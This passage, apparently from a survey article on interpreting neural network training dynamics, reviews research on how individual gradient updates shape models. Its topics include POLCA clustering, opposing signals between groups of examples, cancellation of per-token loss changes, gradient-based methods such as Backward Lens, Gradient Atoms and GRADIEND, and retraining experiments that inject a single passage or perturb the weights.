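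A first test used a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 1,250 additions, each with four output digits, and chose 50 directions. POLCA separated the 5,000 digits both by position and by whether they required carrying a 1. Clustering the digits' loss curves directly also largely separated them by position, because the model learned different positions at different times, but it didn't separate them by carrying.

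The table gives the highest share of digits with a carry in any cluster. It also gives the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning their curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 79% | 2% |
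| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

A carry enters the tens column in 45% of random additions and the hundreds column in about half, so clustering on plain loss did little better than chance. POLCA could take its best cluster from many directions, which gave it more chances to find a good one. That doesn't entirely explain its advantage, because the second direction it found already produced a cluster with 90% carries. Random directions also worked well for carrying, so using high-curvature directions seems to matter mainly for finding late breakthroughs.

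The second test used a model with 40 million weights and text from English Wikipedia. Nobody had a list of skills to look for, so Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled clusters automatically by the parts of speech of each predicted token and the three tokens before it, then refined the labels by hand. They discarded four of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label.

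One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Clustering the plain loss curves revealed only one simple skill, completing nouns split into several tokens, and showed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

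These results describe intervals of about 20 training steps in the arithmetic model and 200 in the English one, not single updates. POLCA treats all the movement between two checkpoints as one long step, so it misses any swing that reverses in between. A few dozen directions also can't capture all the movement of millions of weights, so POLCA's contributions, unlike those from loss change allocation, need not add up to the full change in loss.

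The clusters give a better idea of what the model learned than a list of weights would, but the only evidence for each label is that its examples improved along the same direction at the same time. Showing that movement along a direction taught the model to carry digits would require blocking that movement and checking whether the model still learned to carry.

### Groups of examples with opposing signals

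In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found a pattern between consecutive updates that resembles the opposing loss changes on the noun phrases. They trained ResNet-18, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image. After a step, they took the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them by eye.

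Many of these images formed pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but needed different predictions. For example, one group might contain planes against a blue sky, while the other contained different objects against a blue sky. Cars and trucks were similarly linked by their wheels and headlights. An update that lowered the loss on one group raised it on the other by a similar amount, and a later update did the reverse.

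Such a swing can be hard to see in the overall loss, even in a model with a single weight, w. Suppose the probability that the network gives to "plane" for an image with sky is 1/(1 + e^(−10w)), and half of these images show planes. At w = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 on the planes and 1.31 on the other images. A gradient step on these images with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to −0.13. The loss on the planes rises to 1.55, and the loss on the others falls to 0.24. The average over the sky images rises only from 0.81 to 0.89. If sky images make up 2% of the training set, the overall loss rises by less than 0.002.

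Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by giving the network a plain block of sky colour. Its response to the colour grew rapidly early in training, and the probability it assigned to "plane" then swung up and down from step to step. They conjecture that opposing signals cause the oscillations at the edge of stability.

These are among the clearest cases in which the meaning of a single update can be put into words. For images with sky, one step strengthens the rule "sky means plane" and the next weakens it. A person might not choose this rule, but it is reasonable for a network that can detect sky but cannot yet distinguish birds from planes.

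The oscillations also have a lasting effect. In VGG-11, the response to sky colour slowly shrank as the network oscillated at an ordinary learning rate, but kept growing when the learning rate was too small for oscillation. Rosenfeld and Risteski's explanation is that the group the rule currently harms has the larger loss and therefore the larger gradient, which pushes the network to rely less on the rule.

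Similar pairs appeared in text. For a GPT-2 language model, one pair consisted of passages ending in a colon, with a new line as the next token in one group and "the" in the other. In another pair, the closing quotation mark came before the full stop in one group and after it in the other. With mini-batches, paired groups of images still tended to move in opposite directions, but not at every step, because a batch may contain more of one group than the other.

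This evidence comes from the examples with the most extreme changes, which Rosenfeld and Risteski grouped by visual inspection. It is weaker evidence of what an update does to ordinary examples. The loss on those examples also oscillates to some extent, since it rose on roughly half of all training examples at each step, with both gradient descent and SGD. However, the feature responsible for a small change may have no obvious name. Even for a large change, the feature depends on what the network currently represents as well as on the data. A small network that learned to fit a smooth curve also had opposing groups, although its training points were evenly spaced and contained no outliers.

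Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that, after the first few steps, the greatest curvature in ResNet-18 was almost entirely in the first layer. This may help explain why the first layer of Lan and colleagues' ResNet-20 raised the loss overall, since noisy steps raise it most where curvature is high. But the two networks differ, and neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Cancellation in language models

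In a language model, opposing gradients can involve most of the training data. Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, split the gradient into a part that raises the correct token's logit and a part that lowers the logits of the incorrect tokens. As training continues, the two parts become systematically opposed, so improving the loss along one worsens it along the other. In smaller models, complete opposition reliably coincided with saturation, when the models stop improving.

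Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, moved from parts of the gradient to individual tokens. They trained six models with between 14 million and 472 million parameters in batches of half a million tokens. Between about steps 4,600 and 6,000, depending on the model, the loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. To find out why, they measured how much the changes in loss on different tokens cancelled out:

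D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

If the loss on one token falls by 1 and the loss on another rises by 0.9, the changes add up to −0.1 and their sizes add up to 1.9, so D is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. The size of the change in average loss is exactly M × (1 − D), where M is the average size of the change on a token. The average loss can therefore fall more slowly because the losses on individual tokens change less or because their changes cancel more.

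During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would reduce progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would reduce progress by a factor of 10. Most of the slowdown therefore came from cancellation. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning, because the model can improve on some tokens only by getting worse on others.

These figures compare the model at one step with the model after twice as many steps. Over shorter intervals, more of the change in loss cancels across tokens. Over a single update, cancellation on held-out text was close to its maximum well before the slowdown. The change in average loss after one update is therefore the small remainder of much larger increases and decreases on individual tokens, and it gives little idea of what the update did.

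Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to the gradients. For each weight, they compared the size of the summed gradient with the sum of the sizes of the individual tokens' gradients. The tokens' gradients already opposed each other strongly at the start of training, and this opposition approached its maximum as the loss began to fall more slowly. Computing a separate gradient for every token would have taken about a thousand times as much computation, so they relied mainly on an approximation. They checked it against true per-token gradients in models with up to 144 million parameters and found a similar pattern, although the approximation understated the opposition.

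The link from gradients to losses assumes that the first-order formula holds for each token. They tested this by moving the weights of saved models along their next update and measuring the loss on each token. After the slowdown, the correlation between the first-order predictions and the actual changes was close to 1. This is compatible with the very large first-order errors that Lan and colleagues found, even if we ignore the differences between the networks. A correlation is unaffected by an error that is the same for every token, and such an error can easily exceed the small total change left after the changes on individual tokens cancel.

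Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown, even though the average opposition across their weights was higher. Mircea and colleagues suggest that larger models have more weights with relatively little opposition, which leaves more ways to improve on many tokens at once. They also found that the loss became flatter along the update direction as progress slowed, which is evidence against overshooting as the cause of the slowdown.

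The slowdown divides exactly between M and D, but this doesn't establish that opposed gradients caused the slowdown. Gradients also cancel when the weights reach a good compromise, as in the two-weight network with two conflicting targets. High cancellation in a language model could similarly mean that most of the improvements available to all tokens have already happened. Reducing the opposition directly and checking whether the loss then falls faster would help separate the two explanations. Mircea and colleagues propose methods for reducing the opposition as future work.

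## Reading what a gradient encodes: words, features and clusters of examples

Measuring the loss on every token shows what an update did, but not what information it took from the data. To find that out, some researchers have tried to translate gradients into words, named features or groups of similar documents.

### A complete record of a small language model's training

The online post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes a 2023 experiment in which a team trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and stored the weight changes from every step. The model had 12.2 million weights in three layers. Each layer combined attention heads with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a pair of weight matrices that processes each token separately. Training took five passes through 2,928 batches, each with 20 passages of 35 tokens.

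The record filled 882 GB, even though it left out the two matrices that turn words into vectors and back. With about 28,000 words and 200 numbers per word, those matrices hold roughly 11.2 million of the network's 12.2 million weights, so the record covers every training step but less than a tenth of the weights.

The team first tried to match each update to the text in its batch and found no discernible relationship. They then computed a separate gradient for each passage, which divides every weight's movement into 20 shares. From these shares, they looked for neurons connected with particular words:

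1. At each step, they kept only the largest shifts, equivalent to about 0.13% of the network's weights, and noted which passage caused each one.
2. For each weight, they collected the passages that had moved it sharply at any time during training.
3. They listed words that were unusually common in those passages.
4. They grouped the weights by neuron, switched each neuron off by setting its weights to zero, and checked whether the model's predictions of the listed words changed.

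In the third step, ranking words by count produced "the" and punctuation marks, while ranking them by relative frequency produced rare words such as "krist", which occurred four times. The team settled on a filter that required a minimum count, kept the words with the highest relative frequency, and then chose the most common of those. For one weight, the filter returned "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which were six to ten times as frequent in that weight's passages as in the training set.

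The clearest result came from neuron 96 in the second MLP matrix of the last layer. Its weights often moved sharply on passages containing "war", and on some containing "church" or "storm". In a sample of training text, the model predicted "war" at 232 positions with the neuron on, off or both. Switching the neuron off changed the prediction at 130 of these (56%).

Turning the neuron off typically changed the prediction to "war". For example, when a sentence ended in "the war" and the next began with "the", the intact model predicted its placeholder for unknown words, while the altered model predicted "war" again. The neuron mostly suppressed the word. The word list had correctly linked the neuron to "war", but it did not show whether the neuron made the word more or less likely.

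The label is also incomplete, since switching the neuron off changed all seven predictions involving "kakapo" and 14 of the 25 involving "brigade", though neither word was on the neuron's list. However, the neuron's average activation on "war" was not among the highest or lowest in the last layer, so a search through activations alone would probably have missed it.

The method flagged 46 neurons in total. Of these, 23 matched specific words at least weakly. These 23 neurons were all in the last layer and made up 1.92% of the model's 1,200 MLP neurons. Some matches were much weaker than the one for "war". For example, switching off a neuron linked to sport changed only 14% of the 130 predictions involving "season". Switching off one first-layer neuron changed predictions of 330 different words, only eight of which were on its list.

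Few of the flagged neurons were in earlier layers. The team selected shifts by absolute size, so neurons in layers with larger gradients were more likely to be flagged. The team could not link any words to the updates in attention heads. Switching off neurons there usually made the model predict the same word everywhere, so it was not a useful test.

Setting a neuron's weights to zero is a causal test of what the neuron does in the finished model. It doesn't test what any one update contributed, because it removes the effects of all the neuron's updates at once. The team also ran the test on the same passages it had used to identify the neuron. The matches would be more convincing if they were compared with a count for randomly chosen neurons and words.

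The word lists pool passages from the entire run, so even the "war" result describes a pattern across many updates. The method considers only the largest shifts, so most of the recorded movement remains unexplained. The team noted that it would also miss a feature spread evenly over many neurons. They estimated that a similar record for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need about 490 exabytes, more than 500 million times as much storage as their own record.

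### Tracing a representation back through stored updates

A slightly earlier method used stored updates to explain what a finished network computes for a particular input. A finished weight matrix is its starting value, W₀, plus all the updates that training made to it. For an input x, a layer's output before the activation function is therefore

Wx = W₀x + Δ₁x + Δ₂x + … + Δₜx,

where each Δ is one update and t is the number of updates. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, rank the updates by how strongly each term points in the same direction as the whole output. If a single weight starts at zero and changes by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, its output for an input of 2 is 0.8, and the updates contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4.

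They too found that ordinary mini-batches gave unusable results, so they changed the training so that the loss in each batch came from images of only one class. This let them attribute each update to a class. The batches also included a few images from all the classes, but only to help normalize the activations.

The resulting image classifier was 82% accurate. For a picture of a truck, the updates that contributed most to an early layer's representation came from batches of trucks, and batches of cars were also influential in the middle layers. In one late layer, the top updates came from a confusing mixture of classes, which Pfahler and Morik traced to large updates from the start of training. Storing the 11,685 updates took 1.5 terabytes.

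The sum equals the output exactly, but its terms are hard to interpret. Δ₁x applies the first update to the signal that the layer receives in the finished network, but the earlier layers were sending a different signal when training made that update. The term therefore measures neither the update's effect at the time nor its role in the finished model.

Pfahler and Morik tested a conclusion about whole layers. In a network for classifying graphs of interacting proteins, the terms in all but the last two layers looked much the same for every class, which suggested that the network did not need so many layers. A version with one graph layer instead of five reached 71% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the original. This result supports their conclusion about the layers, but it doesn't show whether individual updates were credited correctly.

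### Backward Lens: words in the gradient matrix

Both of these methods identify an update by the examples that produced it. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) instead translates the gradient matrix into words. The method relies on the fact that a layer's gradient at one token has the form gxᵀ. Here x is the layer's input, which comes from the forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction. The vector g contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and it comes from the backward pass, which carries the error back through the layers.

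Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with x = (2, 0, 1) and g = (−0.5, 0.1). Multiplying every entry of g by every entry of x gives the gradient:

| | First input: 2 | Second input: 0 | Third input: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output: −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second output: 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Every row of the gradient matrix is a multiple of x, and every nonzero column is a multiple of g. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the outputs for x by (0.25, −0.05), a multiple of −g. The step does not change the outputs for an input with only its second entry active.

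This structure leaves far less to interpret. In a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 4,000, one token's gradient has four million entries, but it is the outer product of two vectors with 5,000 entries in total. The gradient for a prompt of n tokens is the sum of n such products, so its rank is at most n. Katz and colleagues tested 100 prompts on GPT-2 models and on Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters. In every MLP layer except the last, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer, the rank was 1 because the loss depended only on the prediction at the final token.

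To turn the vectors into words, they used the logit lens, an existing technique that feeds an intermediate vector directly into the model's output layer and ranks tokens by the resulting probabilities. The vector must be the same length as the model's hidden state, which is true of x for the first MLP matrix and g for the second.

The backward pass begins at the output layer with a weighted sum of token vectors:

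g = ∑ (pₖ − 1[k is the target]) × eₖ.

Here eₖ is token k's vector in the output layer, and its coefficient is the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit. This slope is the factor G in Ren and Sutherland's formula. If the target is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, its vector has a coefficient of −0.98, while all the other coefficients are positive. A gradient step moves against g and therefore towards "Paris". Because the coefficient for "Paris" is negative, the logit lens tends to put "Paris" at the bottom of its ranking for g, so Katz and colleagues read the ranking from the bottom up.

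They call the update "imprint and shift". In the first MLP matrix, it adds or subtracts copies of the input x, which changes how strongly each neuron responds to similar inputs later. In the second matrix, it moves the neurons' output towards the target word. In one of their examples, the training prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target is "Paris". The imprinted input decodes to "team", and the shift is towards "Paris".

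Their other tests mostly agreed with this description. When the target for "Obama grew up in" was "Paris", the second matrices in most layers of the smallest GPT-2 gave "Paris" or related words such as "Macron". Some lower layers were harder to read. In the largest GPT-2, the target was consistently among the lowest-ranked tokens in the final position's g vectors. It generally ranked low at the other positions too, though less clearly in the first and last layers, where some of those vectors were close to zero. Most of the update came from the subject's tokens in the first few layers and from the final token about a quarter to halfway through the network.

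Part of this result follows from the formula. The target's vector has the largest negative coefficient when the backward pass begins, and skip connections carry this vector to earlier layers. When we find "Paris" in the gradient, we therefore learn only that training is making "Paris" more likely, which we already knew from the target. The input vectors may be more informative, because they show which internal signal will trigger the change.

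Katz and colleagues also tested whether the shift was enough to change an answer. They skipped the backward pass and added a multiple of eₜxᵀ to one MLP matrix, where eₜ is the target token's vector and x is the layer's input at the final token. In 1,000 tests, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as leading methods for editing facts. It was worse than ROME, one of those methods, at carrying the new answer over to paraphrases and at leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

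This is causal evidence that the readable part of the gradient can change a prediction. The weaker results on paraphrases suggest that it mainly makes a word more likely after a particular prompt, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count as editing knowledge. The test doesn't show how much of a normal update's effect comes from this part. The two vectors reproduce a token's gradient exactly, but a short list of words leaves out much of what each vector contains, and some vectors gave no clear words.

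The experiments used one prompt at a time, plain SGD and a model that had already finished its original training. Adam would rescale the gradient's entries and could change its rank. In batches as large as those in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the limit on the rank no longer restricts the matrix, and the contributions of a vast number of targets overlap.

### Gradient Atoms: directions that many documents share

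When many documents teach the same skill, the direction their gradients share may be more useful than a list of their target words. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) searched for such directions in the gradients of 5,000 instructions and responses, without specifying any skills in advance. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter language model from Google, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices had 2.2 million weights, all in the attention layers.

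The first stage computes one gradient for each document. The second corrects for curvature, because otherwise the steepest directions would dominate any comparison. In the earlier model of a valley, the curvatures were 1,000 and 1, and the gradient at one point was (10, 0.5). Dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature gives (0.32, 0.50), so the gentle direction now counts for more than the steep one.

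Rosser estimated the curvature from an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients and often used in place of the Hessian. The method keeps only the 50 most important directions for each of the 136 small matrices, reducing a document's gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. It then scales the reduced gradient to unit length so that documents with large gradients don't dominate.

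Sparse dictionary learning then looks for 500 directions, called atoms, so that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each document's gradient. For instance, the gradient for the question "Is 17 + 5 equal to 22?" might combine one atom for arithmetic with another for yes-or-no answers. A penalty controls how many atoms each document uses. With a weak penalty, a typical atom was active in about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and blended unrelated patterns. The stronger penalty Rosser chose reduced this to about 100 documents, and an even stronger one removed every atom from every document.

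To find the atoms most likely to mean something, Rosser took the 20 documents that used each atom most and averaged the cosine similarity between their original gradients. This score, called coherence, would be 1 if all the gradients pointed in the same direction. Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5:

- short factual questions (0.725)
- grammar editing (0.672)
- yes-or-no classification (0.647)
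- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- sorting items into several categories (0.614).

Another 38 atoms scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser regards most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The labels come from reading the top 20 documents for each of the 50 most coherent atoms. Labeling atoms this way is a weaker check than the odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used for weight components, because the labeler already knows which documents belong together.

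Nearly all the labels describe types of task rather than subjects such as science or history. Rosser takes this as evidence that gradients reflect how a model responds more than what it responds about. However, the fine-tuning changed only attention weights, and many researchers think language models store facts mainly in their MLP layers. Training those layers might have produced more atoms for subjects.

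Rosser then converted five atoms back into weight changes and added them to or subtracted them from the model, at five strengths in each direction. For each behaviour, a program checked the model's responses to 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. The table gives the highest and lowest shares of responses with the behaviour across all the settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
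|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Computer code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom affects formatting, since a damaged model is unlikely to produce neat lists by accident. The decreases are harder to interpret because almost any serious damage to a model could stop it from giving a particular type of answer. Rosser reports that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. Small increases, such as the one for numbered lists, are also unconvincing because they come from the best of ten settings. A comparison with random directions of the same length would help separate a specific effect from general damage.

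The steering results also cast doubt on whether the coherence score identifies useful atoms. The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect but a coherence score barely above 0.1, so some of the 457 atoms below that level may also affect behaviour. Rosser doesn't report what share of the gradients the atoms reconstruct, and the projection to 6,800 numbers discards information before the search for atoms. The proportion of labelled atoms is therefore a poor measure of how much of a gradient the method explains.

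*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits gradients from image generators into meaningful directions. Those gradients are taken with respect to the numbers that represent the prompt, not the weights, so the directions don't describe weight updates.

### GRADIEND: one chosen feature

Researchers who already have a feature in mind can look for it directly. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, begin with a sentence with a missing word, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". They compute the model's gradient with "she" as the target and subtract the gradient with "he" as the target.

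For the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, the subtraction has a simple meaning:

loss for "she" − loss for "he" = logit of "he" − logit of "she".

The terms for the rest of the vocabulary cancel out, so the difference between the gradients shows how each weight affects the choice between the two words, regardless of the probability the model gave either word.

GRADIEND is a small network that learns to predict this difference from the gradient for the correct word. Its encoder compresses the whole gradient into one number h between −1 and 1, and its decoder turns h back into a direction in weight space:

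h = tanh(w · gradient + b), direction = h × d + c.

Training adjusts the vectors w, d and c and the number b. Drechsel and Herbold trained separate versions for gender and for pairs of races and religions, on seven language models with up to about three billion parameters. On sentences outside the training set, the correlation between h and the correct label averaged 0.95. It fell to 0.86 when they included unrelated words, for which h should be 0.

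The encoder could achieve this high correlation by recognizing "he" and "she" rather than detecting a general concept such as gender, because the gradient already contains the target word's vector, as Katz and colleagues showed. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) trained a version on some positive and negative words and tested it on others, which makes it harder to rely on recognizing specific words. It separated the new words too, though less clearly than the training words. The direction therefore seems to capture something that words of similar sentiment share.

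The causal test adds a multiple of the decoder's direction to the model's weights. For each model, Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and step size and chose the one that best balanced the probabilities of the two words while preserving general language ability. They then ranked the altered models against other methods for reducing bias on two bias tests. On a scale where 1 is best, the original models averaged 0.17 for gender and the GRADIEND versions averaged 0.46, the highest score for any single method that changes the weights. Combining GRADIEND with a method that filters gender information out of the model's internal vectors raised the score to 0.88.

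Results for race and religion were much less consistent, and some versions noticeably reduced language ability. Drechsel and Herbold attribute this partly to less carefully filtered training sentences, in which "Christian" could be a name and "black" could be just a colour. For gender, the evidence supports a causal label, although it covers only two pronouns and treats gender as binary.

### When a label is narrower than the direction

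A direction can have a real effect and still be mislabeled. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used GRADIEND to study the German words for "the", which depend on a noun's gender and its grammatical role, or case. The same word often covers several combinations of gender and case. For example, "der" is used for masculine subjects, but also for feminine nouns in the genitive and dative, which roughly correspond to "of the" and "to the".

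One version of the direction was trained to change "der" to "die" using only feminine nouns, by contrasting the genitive with the accusative, the case for direct objects. Applying it to GermanBERT, a German language model, raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine nouns in the genitive, the case in which it had been trained on "der". The probability also rose by 1.40 points for feminine nouns in the dative and by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, compared with 0.18 points in text without articles. A rule about the case of feminine nouns should not affect masculine ones, so "der becomes die" is a better label than "feminine genitive becomes accusative".

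The shifts were small because Drechsel and colleagues used only step sizes that kept at least 99% of the model's score on a general language test. They also compared the 1,000 weights that each direction changed most. Among directions for the same pair of articles, the two most similar shared 75% to 90% of these weights, averaged over six models. In a control group of directions for different articles, the figure was 39%.

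Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations rather than abstract grammatical rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the label. Every gradient difference between "der" and "die" starts with the same two word vectors in the output layer, whatever the gender and case. Even a model that chose articles by perfect rules would need some shared weights to produce the word, and changing those weights would affect other sentences. An experiment would need to separate the weights that choose the article from those that produce it to distinguish the two explanations.

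GRADIEND reduces a gradient's millions of numbers to one and learns to reproduce only the difference between two possible targets, so it leaves the rest of the gradient unexplained. Comparing many directions can suggest wider connections, but these need independent tests. Drechsel and Herbold compared 45 pairs of features and found that a multilingual model's direction for "Muslim" was associated with negative sentiment. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had no control directions to show how often such associations arise by chance.

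### Gradients from a finished model

Backward Lens, Gradient Atoms and GRADIEND all interpret gradients computed at one fixed setting of the weights, after the model has learned most of what it knows. Gradients shrink as a model becomes confident, so what it has learned best can be the hardest to detect in them.

Drechsel and colleagues ran into this problem with the German articles. The models often assigned such high probability to the correct article that its gradient was close to zero, which made GRADIEND's training unstable. They therefore used the gradient for the wrong article as the input. That gradient describes the update the model would get from training on a grammatical mistake, which is very different from the updates that taught it the grammar. The edits in Backward Lens similarly train a model to give an answer that contradicts what it has learned.

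Rosser computed gradients on real training documents after the model had already trained on them, so the gradients show what each document would still change rather than what it changed the first time. Repeating the analysis at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning would come closer to interpreting real updates. This may be practical for a small run, since the stages after fine-tuning took about 25 minutes for 5,000 documents, excluding the curvature estimate. However, the atoms might not match from one checkpoint to the next, because the influence of one kind of token on another can reverse during training.

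## Counterfactual experiments: training with and without one example

Gradients can show what a model would learn from an example, but not what role the resulting update plays in the finished model. The most direct way to find out is to train the model again, changing only one thing, and compare the two finished models. Each change requires another full training run, so researchers have mostly done this with small models or tried to estimate the result without retraining.

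### One passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 language models with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters. Each run took 9,536 steps over 2.5 billion tokens of web text, in batches of 256 rows with 1,024 tokens each. At step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch. The new row held a 194-token passage inside a fixed surrounding text. For each of eight random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, they trained four models:

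- one whose new row described Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles
- one whose new row described Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who really did tour with them in 1964
- one whose new row contained random keyboard characters
- a twin that kept the original row.

For each seed, the weights of all four models were identical to the last bit after step 199, and every later calculation was deterministic. Any later difference must therefore come from the replaced row. Each run started from scratch and took 9.8 hours.

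One row is 0.39% of a batch, but replacing it changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length. The row's own gradient was more than four times as long as the batch's average gradient, in which the rows' gradients partly cancel. Speck and Shepard chose the two fluent passages so that the amounts by which they changed the batch's gradient matched to within 0.14%. Any difference between the passages' effects would then be hard to attribute to the size of the change.

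### What the model learned and how much remained

For each passage, Speck and Shepard compared two models with the same seed, only one of which had been trained on that passage. They measured learning in nats, the unit of loss when loss is defined as minus the natural logarithm of a token's probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.104, its loss falls by 0.039 nats.

Fifty steps after the replacement, the model that had seen the passage about the invented pianist predicted it better than the model that had not, by 0.039 nats per token. For the passage about the real drummer, the gain was 0.044 nats per token. Both gains appeared in all eight seeds. The gain on the pianist passage raises the probability of each token by about 4% on average, which makes the whole 194-token passage about 1,900 times as likely.

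The experiment detected no difference for either passage at the end of training. How much this result rules out depends on the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting. The minimum detectable effect is larger when results vary more between seeds.

| Passage | Gain after 50 steps (nats) | Gain at the end (nats) | Minimum detectable effect at the end (nats) |
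|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.0389 | 0.0095 | 0.0249 |
| Real drummer | 0.0437 | −0.0093 | 0.0792 |

The experiment would probably have detected the early gain for the invented pianist if it had persisted in full. However, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.009 to 0.027 nats, which is compatible with the model keeping as much as 70% of that gain. For the real drummer, the minimum detectable effect is larger than the early gain, so the result doesn't rule out that the model kept all of it.

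The two passages also differ in how much related text the models trained on. The training data included an article that mentioned Nicol 25 times. The models probably trained on it after step 200, since 98% of training came later. This could have taught all the models some of the same facts and narrowed the gap between them. No other text in the data mentioned Gizmo Harrington, so his passage is the better test of forgetting.

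Weight decay probably explains only part of the fading. With these learning rates and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone would have left about 73% of the update's direct contribution to the weights. The best estimate of the remaining gain is only about a quarter of the early gain, so later updates probably caused most of the fading.

Speck and Shepard added these exploratory measurements after seeing the results of their planned comparison of the weights. They also found that comparing each model with its twin would have been misleading, because the twin's training lacked the new surrounding text as well as the passage. At the end of training, the largest difference from the twin was on a passage the model had never been trained on.

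### The weights moved far, but the loss barrier stayed low

The distance between the twins' weights grew as the gain on the passage faded. For the text about the invented pianist, the average distance was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end. Across all three texts, changing one row in one early batch moved the final weights by an average of 235. That is 44.1% of the distance between twins with different seeds, which differ in all their starting weights and in the order of their data.

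Speck and Shepard's main measure was the loss barrier, the rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights. To calculate it, they mixed the two models' weights in 21 proportions and measured each mixture's loss on text that none of the models had seen. The barrier was the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeded the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of 0, but their midpoint gives an output of 0 and a loss of 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5.

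The average barrier between an injected model and its twin was 0.148 nats, or 3.0% of the average of 4.93 between seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the replaced row moved the model but kept it within its basin, the region of low loss around it. This is reasonable compared with a change of seed, but at the barrier's highest point, the mixed model gives each token about 14% less probability on average than the two models it came from. Under a strict definition, which requires a negligible barrier, an injected model and its twin do not share a basin.

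The contrast between 44.1% and 3.0% also depends on the two scales. Differences in neuron order inflate the distance between seeds, so removing them would raise the ratio for distance above 44.1%. The barrier between seeds may be near its upper limit, because the mixed models' loss already peaks near 8.1 nats. A barrier also doesn't directly measure a difference in function, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) show.

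The new row's content made no detectable difference to either measure. Random characters moved the weights as far as fluent prose did, to within 2% at every checkpoint. In the planned comparison, the barriers for the two fluent passages differed by 0.007, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Speck and Shepard had planned this comparison to test whether a true statement affects the model differently from a false one, but later described it as a test of whether the subject's presence in the training data matters. With only one pair of passages, the experiment can't separate the effects of truth, familiarity and other differences in wording.

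The timing of a measurement can also change the conclusion. Ten steps after the replacement, the training losses of an injected model and its twin differed by less than 0.0001. The gap grew to about 0.01 by step 300, then shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. Measurements that stopped at step 210 would have missed nearly all of the disturbance.

These results come from one small model size and one row at one early step. Speck and Shepard did not test whether an update late in training, when fewer updates remain to erase it, would leave a lasting trace.

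### Tiny changes to the weights

The final distance was so large because small differences can grow during training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this by changing the weights directly. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches with all other randomness fixed. Some alterations added random noise. Others added the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, rescaled to a chosen length, which is roughly an extra training step.

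Kwok and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNet-20, the image classifier from the loss change allocation studies. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a substantial barrier between the finished networks. The same changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

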